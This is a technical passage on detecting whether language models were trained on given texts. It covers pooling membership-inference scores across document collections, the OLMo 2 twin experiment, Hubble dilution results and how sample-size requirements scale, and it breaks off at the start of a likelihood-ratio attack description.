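The AUC rose from 0.528 for a paragraph to 0.943 for a collection of 500 arXiv documents, with the same underlying scores. Puerto and colleagues call this a compounding effect, and the square-root rule from the previous section explains it. Under this rule, combining 500 independent paragraphs raises an AUC of 0.51 to 0.71 and an AUC of 0.53 to 0.95.

Puerto and colleagues conclude that pooling works as long as the paragraph AUC exceeds 0.51. This is a practical limit for collections of up to 500 documents. By the pooling formula, a paragraph AUC of 0.505 gives a collection AUC of only 0.61 with 500 independent paragraphs, but 0.81 with 5,000. Below 0.51, it is also hard to tell whether there is any signal to pool, since the paragraph AUCs in the table vary by 0.004 to 0.015 between runs. Exceeding 0.51 does not guarantee success either. FreeLaw had a paragraph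 AUC of 0.526, which should give a collection AUC of 0.93 with 500 independent paragraphs, but the measured collection AUC was 0.551.

Short documents fail for a different reason, which is that they have too few paragraphs. A document with three paragraphs, each with an AUC of 0.53, reaches only 0.55 even if the paragraphs are independent, while one with 28 such paragraphs could reach 0.65. The average Wikipedia article in these experiments had 727 tokens, about a twentieth of the length of an arXiv paper, so there was little to pool within each article. A tester can still reach a verdict on a collection of short documents by adding more of them. Pooling doesn't help if the individual scores have an AUC of 0.5, so long documents don't help when paragraph scores are at that level, and sentence scores can't be combined into a useful paragraph score.

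The paper's poster summarises these results with the claim that detection needs "10k+ tokens", roughly the length of one arXiv paper. At that length, document AUCs on arXiv reached about 0.7. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.697 means detecting between 5 and 6 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The collection that reached an AUC of 0.943 contained about 7 million tokens.

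### Checking the prediction on arXiv

The arXiv result can be used to test the pooling formula. For this source and model, Puerto and colleagues report a paragraph AUC of 0.528 in the main results and 0.557 in the appendix, possibly for paragraphs of different lengths. The calculation below uses 0.528 because it appears alongside the collection result.

At 2,048 tokens per paragraph, an average arXiv paper has about seven paragraphs, so 500 papers have 3,500. If all of them were independent, the predicted AUC would be

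Φ(√3,500 × Φ⁻¹(0.528)) = Φ(4.16) = 0.99998

The measured value of 0.943 corresponds to only about 506 independent paragraphs, or about one per paper. With the figure of 0.557, the 500 papers are equivalent to only 121 independent paragraphs.

Correlation between paragraphs of the same paper may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. If seven paragraphs from a paper carried no more information than one, the document AUC would be 0.528, the same as the paragraph AUC, rather than 0.697. Even seven independent paragraphs with an AUC of 0.528 would give a document AUC of only 0.574. With a paragraph AUC of 0.557, they would give 0.648, which is within the reported variation. The higher paragraph AUC therefore fits the document result better but the collection result worse.

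Noise in the comparison set may account for another part of the gap. Each collection's average is measured against an average from known non-members, which also has chance error. If Puerto and colleagues drew a new comparison set of equal size for each collection, the noise variance would double. This doubling and a correlation of 0.4 between paragraphs of the same paper would together lower the prediction from 0.99998 to 0.944. The agreement with the measured value is weak evidence for this explanation, because other combinations would fit equally well.

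The measured AUC is uncertain because the pool of documents is finite. A thousand collections of 500 papers are drawn from at most 4,800 non-member papers, so each paper appears about a hundred times. If the pool happens to contain papers that are unusually easy to predict, almost every collection will include some of them, and drawing more collections won't correct for this. With 4,800 papers in each pool, a different and equally good selection of papers could easily have produced an AUC anywhere from 0.90 to 0.97.

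Chance differences between the pools have a larger effect when the pools are smaller. With 2,000 documents in each pool, they could easily move the AUC for 500-document collections from 0.50 to 0.31 or 0.69, even if training left no trace.

The other two sources in the table have much shorter documents, so counting one paragraph per document is more reasonable for them. The formula then predicts 0.90 for Wikipedia, where the measured value was 0.844, and 0.73 for HackerNews, where it was 0.709. The HackerNews prediction is very sensitive to the paragraph AUC, which had a standard deviation of 0.015. Lowering or raising the AUC by that amount changes the prediction to 0.41 or 0.93. Pooling magnifies errors in the paragraph AUC as well as real signal, which helps explain the standard deviation of 0.340.

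### From an AUC to a verdict

An AUC measures how well scores rank many collections, but the newspaper has only one archive, so it needs a threshold score to reach a verdict. If collection scores follow bell curves and the tester knows how unused collections usually score, a test on 500 arXiv papers would detect training 72 per cent of the time at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Reaching 80 per cent would take about 620 papers, or between 450 and 800 if the AUC is anywhere within one standard deviation of its average. For Wikipedia, the same calculation gives about 1,500 articles, with a range of 400 to 4,900. The HackerNews results vary too much to support an estimate.

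Puerto and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the comparison set and the AUC. They concluded that a tester doesn't need a large held-out collection, and suggested that data providers could use documents they had filtered out before publication. But the AUC measures only how well the scores rank collections. If every collection is compared with the same non-members, an unrepresentative set raises or lowers all the scores together and leaves the ranking almost unchanged. In a single dispute, the same error could move the only score across the threshold. Documents that a provider filtered out may also differ systematically from the ones it kept. The newspaper therefore still needs enough unpublished articles to satisfy the sample-size formula, and they have to resemble the published ones.

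## How much evidence one exposure leaves: the OLMo 2 twin experiment

The sample-size formulas need an effect size, which measures the effect of training only if members and non-members differ in no other way. In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology came close to meeting that condition by using coin flips to choose which documents a model would train on. They repeated an official training run of an open model, replaced about one in every 740 tokens with their own text, and compared the result with the developer's released model.

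### Two runs from the same starting point

The experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), releases the training data, the code and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, describes a first stage of 4 trillion tokens and a second stage, which developers call mid-training, of 50 billion. Half of the mid-training data is high-quality web text, and the rest is academic papers, questions and answers, instructions and mathematics. During mid-training, the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters, falls steadily to zero.

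A random seed determines the order in which the model reads its data. Banaei and colleagues used Ai2's seed to rebuild the sequence of 12.2 million chunks, each 4,096 tokens long, from the official mid-training run. They replaced 24,081 of those chunks with their own documents and trained a new model on the modified sequence, starting from the same checkpoint as the official run. Ai2's released model, which they call the twin, had read the original chunks at those positions, so it shows roughly what the new model would have been like without the inserted documents.

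The documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. Banaei and colleagues grouped them by source and length, sorted each group by how predictable the texts were to the starting checkpoint, and paired neighbours. They then randomly chose one document from each of the 7,814 pairs to include in the training data and kept the other out. The newspaper from the earlier examples cannot randomize its articles this way because its editors already chose which ones to publish, and their reasons may have affected how predictable the articles are.

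Some pairs served special purposes, such as testing the effect of training a model on the same paper many times. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once and had probably not been trained on either document before. To check for earlier exposure, Banaei and colleagues searched all the released pretraining and mid-training data for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 candidates before training. Shorter overlaps and paraphrases may remain.

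They measured the effect of training with a quantity they call gain:

gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_twin(d)

L is the average log-probability per token of document d under each model, so the gain is the reference ratio with the twin as the reference model. The logarithms are natural, so the gain is in nats per token. A gain of 0.01 means that tokens became about 1 per cent more probable on average.

An inserted document's gain comes partly from training on that document and partly from training on thousands of similar texts, which made even the held-out documents more probable. The within-pair contrast corrects for the second effect by subtracting the held-out partner's gain from the inserted document's gain. Suppose the inserted paper averages −2.500 under the twin and −2.460 under the new model, while its partner goes from −2.520 to −2.498. The gains are 0.040 and 0.022, so the contrast is 0.018.

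This design measures counterfactual memorisation, which *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) had defined as how much training on a text at one step changes the model's performance on that text at a later step. Nobody can observe the same model trained both with and without a text, so that paper's method estimates averages over groups of texts. The twin supplies the missing outcome more directly, but for all the inserted documents together, not for each one. The two runs also differed in hardware and some software settings (Ai2 used 256 processors and Banaei and colleagues used 16), which may have shifted some scores. Checkpoints from the middle of the run suggest that these differences did not bias the contrasts, because the average contrast was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero just before the new model reached the inserted documents.

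### A consistent rise that seldom identifies a document

At the end of mid-training, the average contrast over the 4,832 pairs was 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.0004. Over a 1,000-token document, that adds up to 22 nats, which makes the whole text about four billion times more probable. The standard deviation of the contrasts was 0.0309, so the effect size was 0.71.

The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4 per cent of pairs, whereas a normal distribution with an effect size of 0.71 would give only 76 per cent. A minority of extreme contrasts therefore inflates the standard deviation, and most contrasts are more consistent than it suggests.

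A tester who accuses a developer of training on a single document has no twin to compare it with, so the tester must set a score threshold. When members were compared with the held-out documents as a group, the AUC was 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test flagged 3.8 per cent of members, whereas an AUC of 0.767 would correspond to about 10 per cent if the scores were normally distributed. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it flagged 0.19 per cent.

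The shortfall arose partly because average gains differed between sources. The arXiv papers had the highest gains whether or not they were in the training data. A single threshold therefore has to be high enough to exclude held-out arXiv papers, and most training documents from other sources fall below it. Using a separate threshold for each source raised the detection rate to 16.5 per cent on average, with large differences between sources.

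| Source | Average contrast (nats per token) | AUC | Members flagged at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training snapshot | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the cut-off | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Shortened arXiv papers | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

Weighted by the number of pairs, these AUCs average 0.82, so an inserted document outscores a held-out document from the same source 82 per cent of the time. It outscores a random held-out document 77 per cent of the time and its matched partner 85 per cent, so the same signal is easier to detect when the comparison text is more similar to the inserted document.

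The reliability of a flag also depends on the share of tested documents that are members. With the single threshold, 79 per cent of flagged documents are members if half of all candidates are, but this falls to 17 per cent if one candidate in twenty is a member and below 1 per cent if one in five hundred is. Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping the expected share of wrong identifications at 5 per cent. They could identify none using the reference ratio and one comparison group for all sources, even when half of the candidates were members.

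A variant, the standardized ratio, did somewhat better. It divides a document's reference ratio by the standard error of that ratio, estimated from the differences at individual tokens:

standardized ratio = mean(ℓₜ − ℓₜʳᵉᶠ) / (s / √T_eff)

Here s is the standard deviation of the token differences, and T_eff is the effective number of tokens, which is smaller than T because neighbouring differences are correlated. For the median document, T_eff was 74 per cent of T. The AUC barely changed, at 0.778, but the detection rate at a 1 per cent FPR rose from 3.8 to 8.8 per cent with one threshold, and from 16.5 to 31.4 per cent with one threshold per source. With one threshold, the gain came mostly from long documents, whose average differences have small standard errors, and 399 of the 427 members flagged were arXiv papers. Even with this statistic, the attempt to name members identified only about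 54 of the 4,832 members, along with three non-members, when half of the candidates were members.

### The same scores, pooled

A collection test that uses the reference ratio needs thirteen pairs for 80 per cent power. With the standardized ratio, the effect size for pairs is 1.04, and Banaei and colleagues found by repeated sampling that seven pairs are enough.

Matching reduces the number of documents needed. The effect size of 0.77 for unpaired documents, given earlier, requires 21 documents in each group instead of 13 pairs. With pairs, the tester can also use a simpler test, which is to count the pairs in which the suspect document has the larger gain and report use if there are at least ten out of thirteen. If the developer did not use the collection and the suspect document in each pair was determined by chance, the count reaches ten 4.6 per cent of the time. If the suspect document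 has the larger gain in 85.4 per cent of pairs, the measured rate, the count reaches ten 89 per cent of the time. This is better than the 81 per cent that Banaei and colleagues measured for a t-test on thirteen pairs, because extreme values do not affect a count.

The pooled AUCs given earlier for unpaired documents were 0.949 for averages of ten and 0.990 for averages of twenty. If the tester knows how unused collections score, these correspond to a power of about 75 per cent with ten documents and about 95 per cent with twenty, at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The normal formula predicts higher AUCs and would give a power of 95 per cent with only ten documents.

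Banaei and colleagues chose the reference ratio as their main score before the experiment, but added the collection tests and the standardized ratio after writing the protocol. This matters little for the figure of thirteen pairs, which follows directly from the effect size of the reference ratio. The figure of seven pairs depends on the standardized ratio, although that score has no setting they could have tuned to the data.

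The figure of 13 pairs is also based on a mixture of sources, whereas a real archive usually comes from one. For arXiv papers alone, the effect size for pairs was 0.61, which requires 17 pairs. For StackExchange posts, the AUC of 0.962 implies that two or three documents in each group might be enough, although the normal formula is unreliable for such small samples.

### What a poorer reference model costs

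No outsider has the twin of a model under investigation. Banaei and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with references that an outsider might have.

| Reference model | AUC | Members flagged at 1% FPR | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Ai2's mid-training run with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Ai2's checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
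| None (mean loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |

The second reference already existed because Ai2 had run mid-training three times. Ai2 kept one run as the final model and describes the other two as exploratory. The run that Banaei and colleagues used as a reference was trained on the same data as the twin, but in a different order. On documents that neither run was trained on, the two differed by 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. That noise makes up about 12 per cent of the variance of the contrasts, so changing the seed requires only one extra pair.

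An outsider would struggle to match this because the second run used exactly Ai2's data mixture, and few developers publish theirs in enough detail to copy. The result shows that random differences between training runs are not the obstacle. It doesn't show how much worse a reference becomes when the tester has to guess the mixture.

The checkpoint from before mid-training is easier to get than a twin, if the developer releases one. Subtracting its scores corrects for how difficult each text was at the start of mid-training, but not for the effect of the next 50 billion tokens, which made some kinds of text much more predictable than others. With this reference, the effect size for pairs falls to 0.27, and averaging ten documents gives an AUC of 0.771, about the same as a single document gives with the twin.

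The high detection rates for short texts also depend on a close reference model. With a separate threshold for each source, the detection rate is 16.5 per cent when the twin is the reference, 8.2 per cent with the retrained model and 2.8 per cent with the older checkpoint.

Without a reference model, members are still about 0.022 nats per token more probable than comparable non-members, but an AUC of 0.519 implies that mean loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 nats. Differences in difficulty are therefore about fifteen times as large as the effect of training. Subtracting the twin's scores reduces that variation about tenfold. Without the subtraction, the formula for unpaired texts gives a requirement of around 2,700 documents in each group. Pairs matched on difficulty would reduce that number, but Banaei and colleagues used the older checkpoint to match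 theirs, so such pairs already contain some of the information a reference model provides.

The best score without a reference was called surprise. At each position, it takes the log-probability of the actual token and subtracts the average log-probability of all possible tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. This partly corrects for positions where almost any word could follow. Its AUC was 0.566, which corresponds to about 220 documents in each group, and it flagged 1.6 per cent of members at a 1 per cent FPR.

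Another experiment with random insertion gave similar results for a larger model. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on general text with book passages, biographies and benchmark questions inserted between zero and 256 times. For texts that appeared once in the 500 billion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, four scores that don't use a reference had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58. By the same formula, a collection test would need about 150 to 1,900 texts in each group, depending on the score and the kind of text.

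On StackExchange posts, the better reference-free scores reached an AUC of about 0.61 in the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, while Min-K% reached only 0.513 in the twin experiment. Part of the difference is probably because each member in the benchmark had appeared in the training data six times. The benchmark also didn't match members and non-members on difficulty, so some of the 0.61 may come from differences in how predictable the posts were regardless of training.

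The ranking of scores differs too. Min-K%++, a version of Min-K% that adjusts each token's log-probability for the model's expected log-probability and its spread, was better than Min-K% in the twin experiment (0.559 against 0.527) and for texts that the *Hubble* model had read once. It was much worse in the results of Shi and colleagues (0.56 against 0.66). None of these scores is therefore a safe default for a tester without a reference model, who should choose one by testing them on calibration texts similar to the suspect set.

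### Why extra tokens stop helping

To measure how text length affects detection, Banaei and colleagues used the 1,616 pairs of arXiv papers in which both papers had at least 4,096 tokens. Scoring only the first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587, and scoring the first 4,096 gave 0.726. Scoring the rest of each paper added almost nothing.

Document scores vary for two reasons. Some tokens happen to gain more than others, and this noise averages out as the text gets longer. Documents also differ in their true average gain, perhaps because the model was trained on more text similar to some of them than to others. Scoring more of the same document cannot remove this second kind of variation.

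For arXiv papers, token noise accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance of the contrasts. The number of pairs a test needs is proportional to that variance, so even infinitely long papers would reduce the number only from 17 to about 15. For the shorter Wikipedia and StackExchange documents, the share is 45 per cent, so tests on longer texts of the same kind could need up to 45 per cent fewer pairs.

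The pattern was similar for papers that were in the training data only in shortened form, with an AUC of 0.61 for 512-token versions and 0.80 for 4,096-token ones. With only 50 pairs at each length, either figure could be off by about 0.1, so the apparent advantage over full papers may be due to chance.

StackExchange posts were by far the easiest to detect, even though short documents have more token noise. The posts average about 800 tokens, against nearly 9,000 for the arXiv papers. Their average contrast was only slightly larger than that of the arXiv papers, so the difference comes mainly from how much the gains varied between documents. If scores follow bell curves, the AUCs imply that gains varied nearly three times as much among arXiv papers as among StackExchange posts. Banaei and colleagues describe the posts as short and often formulaic, which may make the model's response to them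 more uniform.

The experiment may have exaggerated the contrast, because arXiv papers supplied 90 per cent of the inserted tokens. Each paper's score therefore also reflects what the model learned from thousands of other inserted papers, which probably helped it more with some papers than with others. This effect might vary less between papers if a developer added one archive to a much larger and more varied dataset.

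The total number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to a test's strength. With a reference as close as the twin, a handful of StackExchange posts totaling a few thousand tokens could provide similar evidence to seventeen arXiv papers cut to 4,096 tokens each, which total about 70,000 tokens.

### Conditions that made detection easier

Every inserted document began at the start of a 4,096-token chunk, and Banaei and colleagues divided it at the same points when they scored it. The model therefore predicted each token from the same preceding text in training and in the test. Developers usually pack documents together, so a document can start mid-chunk, after unrelated text. A tester who doesn't know where the document started can't reproduce that context and may measure a smaller effect.

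The experiment also covers only one model, with a billion parameters, and the last 50 billion tokens before post-training. Repeating the first stage of 4 trillion tokens would have cost too much. A document from that stage would have been followed by far more training, and the traces of documents inserted early in mid-training had already faded considerably by the time mid-training ended. Post-training reduced the average effect much less, and repeating a document increased the effect.

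The form of the text also matters. In 278 pairs, Banaei and colleagues inserted text from one paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it, and took the held-out partner's text from a PDF. The twin had trained on neither, yet its scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, so the comparison could not measure membership. They then removed this difference by scoring both papers in the same form in 271 pairs. With PDF text for both, the contrast was about 35 per cent as large as with LaTeX text, with a confidence interval from 10 to 53 per cent.

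A publisher that has only PDFs might therefore measure about a third of the effect if the developer trained on LaTeX source. If the scores varied as much as before, the test would need about eight times as many pairs, with a range of four to a hundred times as many across that confidence interval.

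## Corpus size and single-pass training

Banaei and colleagues studied a single exposure near the end of training, but most texts appear earlier, usually once or a few times in a training run of trillions of tokens. A larger corpus weakens the trace of each text in three ways.

In a larger corpus, each document supplies a smaller share of the training updates. OLMo 2's mid-training run has 23,852 updates, each averaged over 512 chunks of text, so a document that fills one chunk contributes 1/512 of one update. With ten times as much data and the same batch size, the run would have ten times as many updates, and the document would still contribute to only one.

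Later updates overwrite part of the trace because they change the same parameters. In the twin experiment, documents from the first 4,000 updates had kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end of mid-training.

More data also makes a model better at predicting text it did not train on, which narrows the gap between members and non-members. Much of that text partly repeats the training data. Duan and colleagues found that, in the average held-out arXiv paper from the Pile, 39 per cent of seven-word sequences also occur in the training set. For GitHub code, the figure was 77 per cent.

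In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) related this loss of signal to a limit on how much a model can store. They trained small models on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn, and found that the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, memorisation of individual sequences decreased as the training set grew beyond that capacity. They then fitted a formula that uses the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity to predict how well a loss threshold identifies members. It predicted an F1 score of 0.55 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 171 million sequences of 64 tokens, or about seven tokens per parameter, and the measured score was 0.546. (F1 combines the share of members flagged with the share of flags that are correct, and 0.5 corresponds to guessing here.) The formula predicts 0.5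 at 100 or more tokens per parameter, and OLMo 2 1B was trained on about 4,000 per parameter.

That prediction concerns single short sequences and does not rule out a corpus-level test. The formula is accurate only to one or two percentage points, and pooling across texts can exploit an advantage that small. In the experiments behind the formula, the number of passes over the data also changed with corpus size. Training lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 500 passes over four million sequences but only 250 over eight million. Each text in a larger dataset therefore had fewer exposures as well as more competition from other texts.

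### A theorem about a linear classifier

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) introduced the pooled approach in *Dataset Inference*, three years before it was adapted to language models. They aimed to detect stolen image classifiers by checking whether a suspect model was unusually confident about the owner's training data. To explain why pooling should work, they analysed a model simple enough to solve by hand.

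Each example in this model has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The first group always equals y times a fixed vector, so it reveals the label. The other D features, written z, are random noise with variance σ² and have nothing to do with the label. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total is its prediction. The weights start at zero. Training visits each of m examples once and adds y times the example's features to the weights, so the weights on the noise features end up as

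w = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₘzₘ

The score is the margin, which is y times the classifier's output and measures how confidently the classifier gives the correct label. The informative features contribute the same amount to every margin. The noise features contribute y(z·w), which is a sum of m products, one per training example.

For a new example, each product averages zero. For a training example, one of the products is that example's noise multiplied by itself, which averages Dσ². Training on an example therefore raises its margin by Dσ² on average, however large the training set is. The products with other examples average zero but vary, and together they have a standard deviation of about √(mD)·σ². The effect size is the first quantity divided by the second:

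d = √(D/m)

The formula AUC = Φ(d/√2) then gives

AUC = Φ(√(D/2m))

This is the theorem's expression for success on a single example. It approaches one half as m grows because an example's own contribution stays the same size while the interference from the others increases. With 900 noise features and 50,000 training examples, the formula gives 0.538, but the paper reports 0.526, which is close to the accuracy of the best single threshold (0.527).

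The owner of a stolen dataset can do better by averaging the margins of all m training examples and comparing the result with the average for m new ones. Averaging divides the noise by √m, which cancels its growth. The difference has a mean of Dσ² and a variance of 2Dσ⁴, and a threshold halfway between zero and the mean gives the right answer with probability

Φ(√D / (2√2))

The size of the training set no longer appears, and with 900 noise features the chance of error is about 10⁻²⁶. (The proof treats the margins as independent, although any two training examples share a product. Allowing for this raises the variance to 3Dσ⁴ when the model did train on the owner's data, which leaves the conclusion intact.)

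The cancellation works only because the owner tests the entire training set. If the owner tests n examples against n new ones, the sample-size formula requires

n = 12.37 · m/D

In the worked example, that is 687 examples, or 1.4 per cent of the training set. With five million training examples, the same percentage is 68,700 examples. The newspaper's archive does not grow when a developer adds other people's text, so the newspaper's test would weaken as the corpus grew.

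The theorem describes how each example's share of the updates shrinks, but it leaves out overwriting and generalisation. The classifier's weights are a plain sum, so the order of the examples makes no difference, and pure noise has no pattern that the classifier could learn from one example and apply to another. Every example also counts equally, however well the classifier already predicts it, whereas a language model learns less from text it already predicts well. Maini and colleagues argue that more parameters can only help the test, but they do not prove this for deep networks. In their experiments on image classifiers, 50 training images were enough to identify a stolen model with more than 99 per cent confidence. But image classifiers usually make many passes over their training data, so this result is weak evidence about text that a language model processed once.

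### Near-chance results on Pythia

The early Min-K% results suggested that even single texts might be detectable. Duan and colleagues changed that expectation by taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. For each of seven sources, they used 1,000 extracts of 100 to 200 words from each set, excluding non-members that shared more than 80 per cent of their 13-word sequences with the training data.

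On a sample from the whole Pile, mean loss had an AUC of 0.513 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The reference ratio reached 0.558 with StableLM, a separately developed 3-billion-parameter model, as the reference. GitHub was the only source on which any of the five attacks exceeded 0.6. Duan and colleagues attribute this to their filter, which left mostly unusual files as non-members because code is so repetitive. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC of the reference ratio on the same model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, which shows how much a difference in dates can raise the AUC.

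The whole-Pile sample had 10,000 texts in each group, which gives the AUC of 0.513 a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.505 to 0.521. Across that range, a corpus-level test would need between 2,200 and 39,000 texts per group, compared with about 290 for the reference ratio. Some of the small advantage may come from the filtered GitHub files, in which case a test on ordinary text would need more.

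To study the effect of the amount of training data, Duan and colleagues tested checkpoints from a single pass over the deduplicated Pile. At each checkpoint, they took members from the preceding 100 training steps, about 210 million tokens, so that all members were equally recent, and they kept the non-members fixed. The AUC began near chance, rose sharply within a few thousand steps, and then gradually declined, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, whose AUC stayed near chance throughout.

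The decline fits the idea that a model generalises better and overfits less as it trains on more data. The learning rate could also cause it, because the rate falls over most of a Pythia run and later texts produce smaller updates. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Overwriting cannot explain the decline, because at every checkpoint the model had done hardly any training since it saw the members.

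Another experiment varied the number of epochs while training each 2.8-billion-parameter model on a total of 55 billion tokens of web text. One model went through its dataset once, and others went through smaller datasets up to 14 times. The AUC rose roughly in line with the number of epochs. At 14 epochs, each text supplied 14 times as large a share of the updates, and the dataset contained only about 4 billion distinct tokens. Both changes should strengthen the trace, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

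Preliminary tests on the first OLMo models, which were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, gave similar results. On web text, mean loss had an AUC of 0.515 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.516 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On Wikipedia, both AUCs were slightly below 0.5.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) found a faint trace of training in newer OLMo models by comparing two models' predictions of the same sentence. The study scored 747 sentences from six novels with an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, and counted the exact copies of each sentence in both training corpora. If training leaves a trace, the model whose corpus contained more copies should predict the sentence better. Within each novel, the rank correlation was −0.084 for the models with about 7 billion parameters (p = 0.016) and −0.065 for those with 12 to 13 billion (p = 0.067),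 where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Copy counts therefore explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. The 747 sentences were enough to detect the trace in the smaller models, even though they had only 10 to 16 words each, which makes individual scores very noisy, and the exact counts missed copies with different punctuation.

### Dilution in the Hubble models

Unlike these studies, *Hubble* trained the same model on the same inserted texts in corpora of different sizes. It used models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens, with the smaller corpus a subset of the larger. For each combination of model size and corpus size, the researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with insertions.

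They chose the number of copies of each text at random from 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, using fewer of these levels for smaller sets of texts. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents, as in normal training data, and removed 7,540 documents that already contained inserted material. The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

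With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly all tasks. *Hubble* calls this dilution and concludes that memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus. The comparison clearly supports the direction of the effect, but two corpus sizes are not enough to establish that five copies in 500 billion tokens have the same effect as one copy in 100 billion.

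The published membership results cover only the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the AUC of mean loss for each number of copies. The passages come from little-known books. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions.

| Model and text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, book passages | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
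| 8B, biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8B, MMLU questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1B, book passages | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| 1B, biographies | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 1B, MMLU questions | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.748 | 1.000 |

The models without insertions provide a check on these figures. The 8-billion-parameter version never trained on the book passages, yet mean loss separated the one-copy passages from the zero-copy passages with an AUC of 0.522. The one-copy passages happened to be slightly easier to predict, which can occur because random assignment balances the groups only on average.

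When the signal is weak, correcting for the effect size found in the model without insertions can change how many passages a corpus-level test needs. An AUC of 0.539 implies about 650 passages in each group, but subtracting that effect size raises the requirement to about 3,400. For biographies, the chance effect had the opposite sign, so the same correction reduces the requirement from 680 to 410.

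### What dilution could mean for sample size

Suppose that the effect size of a single exposure falls in proportion to the size of the corpus, while the model and everything else stay the same. This is an assumption that nobody has yet tested directly. The number of texts needed depends on 1/d², so if the corpus grows from N₀ to N tokens, the requirement grows from n₀ to

n = n₀ · (N/N₀)²

A corpus five times as large would require 25 times as many documents, and one ten times as large would require 100 times as many. In the linear classifier, however, the effect size falls only with the square root of the training set's size, so the number of documents needed grows in proportion to N.

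The table applies both rules to the corrected figure of 410 biographies at 500 billion tokens, for an 8-billion-parameter model and mean loss. The other rows are extrapolations. The largest corpus is about the size of the one Meta used to train Llama 3.

| Corpus size (tokens) | Texts per group if d falls with N | Texts per group if d falls with √N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 16 | 82 |
| 500 billion | 410 | 410 |
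| 4 trillion | 26,000 | 3,300 |
| 15 trillion | 370,000 | 12,000 |

A large newspaper might have 370,000 published articles, but it would also need an equal number of comparable articles that the developer could not have used. Meeting the smaller figure of 12,000 would be difficult but more realistic. A close reference model would reduce the numbers in both columns.

Some indirect evidence supports the stricter rule. If relative frequency determines the effect, 16 copies in a corpus should act like one copy in a corpus a sixteenth of the size. Converting the AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model into effect sizes, with the same correction, shows that 16 copies had about 15 times the effect of one copy for book passages, 10 times for biographies and 18 times for MMLU questions. The effect was roughly proportional to frequency, although the one-copy estimates are imprecise. However, using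 a smaller corpus would also shorten the training run, which adding copies does not do.

The OLMo 2 results suggest that total corpus size is only part of the explanation. When Banaei and colleagues inserted their documents, the model had already processed 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger Hubble corpus contains. Mean loss still had an AUC of 0.519 after one exposure, about the same as the 0.499 to 0.520 for the 1-billion-parameter Hubble model. The comparison is loose because the texts differed, but it is consistent with the amount of training after a text mattering more than the amount before it. If so, the proportional rule might suit texts scattered throughout a training run but underestimate how detectable texts near the end are.

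Researchers could test the rule without training new models, because the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens are public. For biographies that appeared once, the proportional rule predicts a corrected AUC of about 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The square-root rule predicts 0.61, and the AUC would be 0.55 if corpus size made no difference.

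## Model size

If the training data stay the same, a larger model usually retains a stronger trace of each text, so a test needs fewer documents. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and the dilution described in the previous section can cancel this advantage.

The *Hubble* results in the previous section show the effect of size on its own. For biographies that appeared 16 times, the sample-size formula gives about 24 biographies per group for the 1-billion-parameter model and about four for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the formula is unreliable for samples that small.

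### A likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models

Measuring how detectability changes between two model sizes requires testing sizes in between. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on C4, a public collection of web text. The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and have between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The team used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues had developed on smaller models.

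1. Collect twice as many texts as one model will train on, and train 128 reference models, each on a random half. About 64 of the models have then trained on any given text, and about 64 have not.
2. Compute the loss of every reference model on the text in question.
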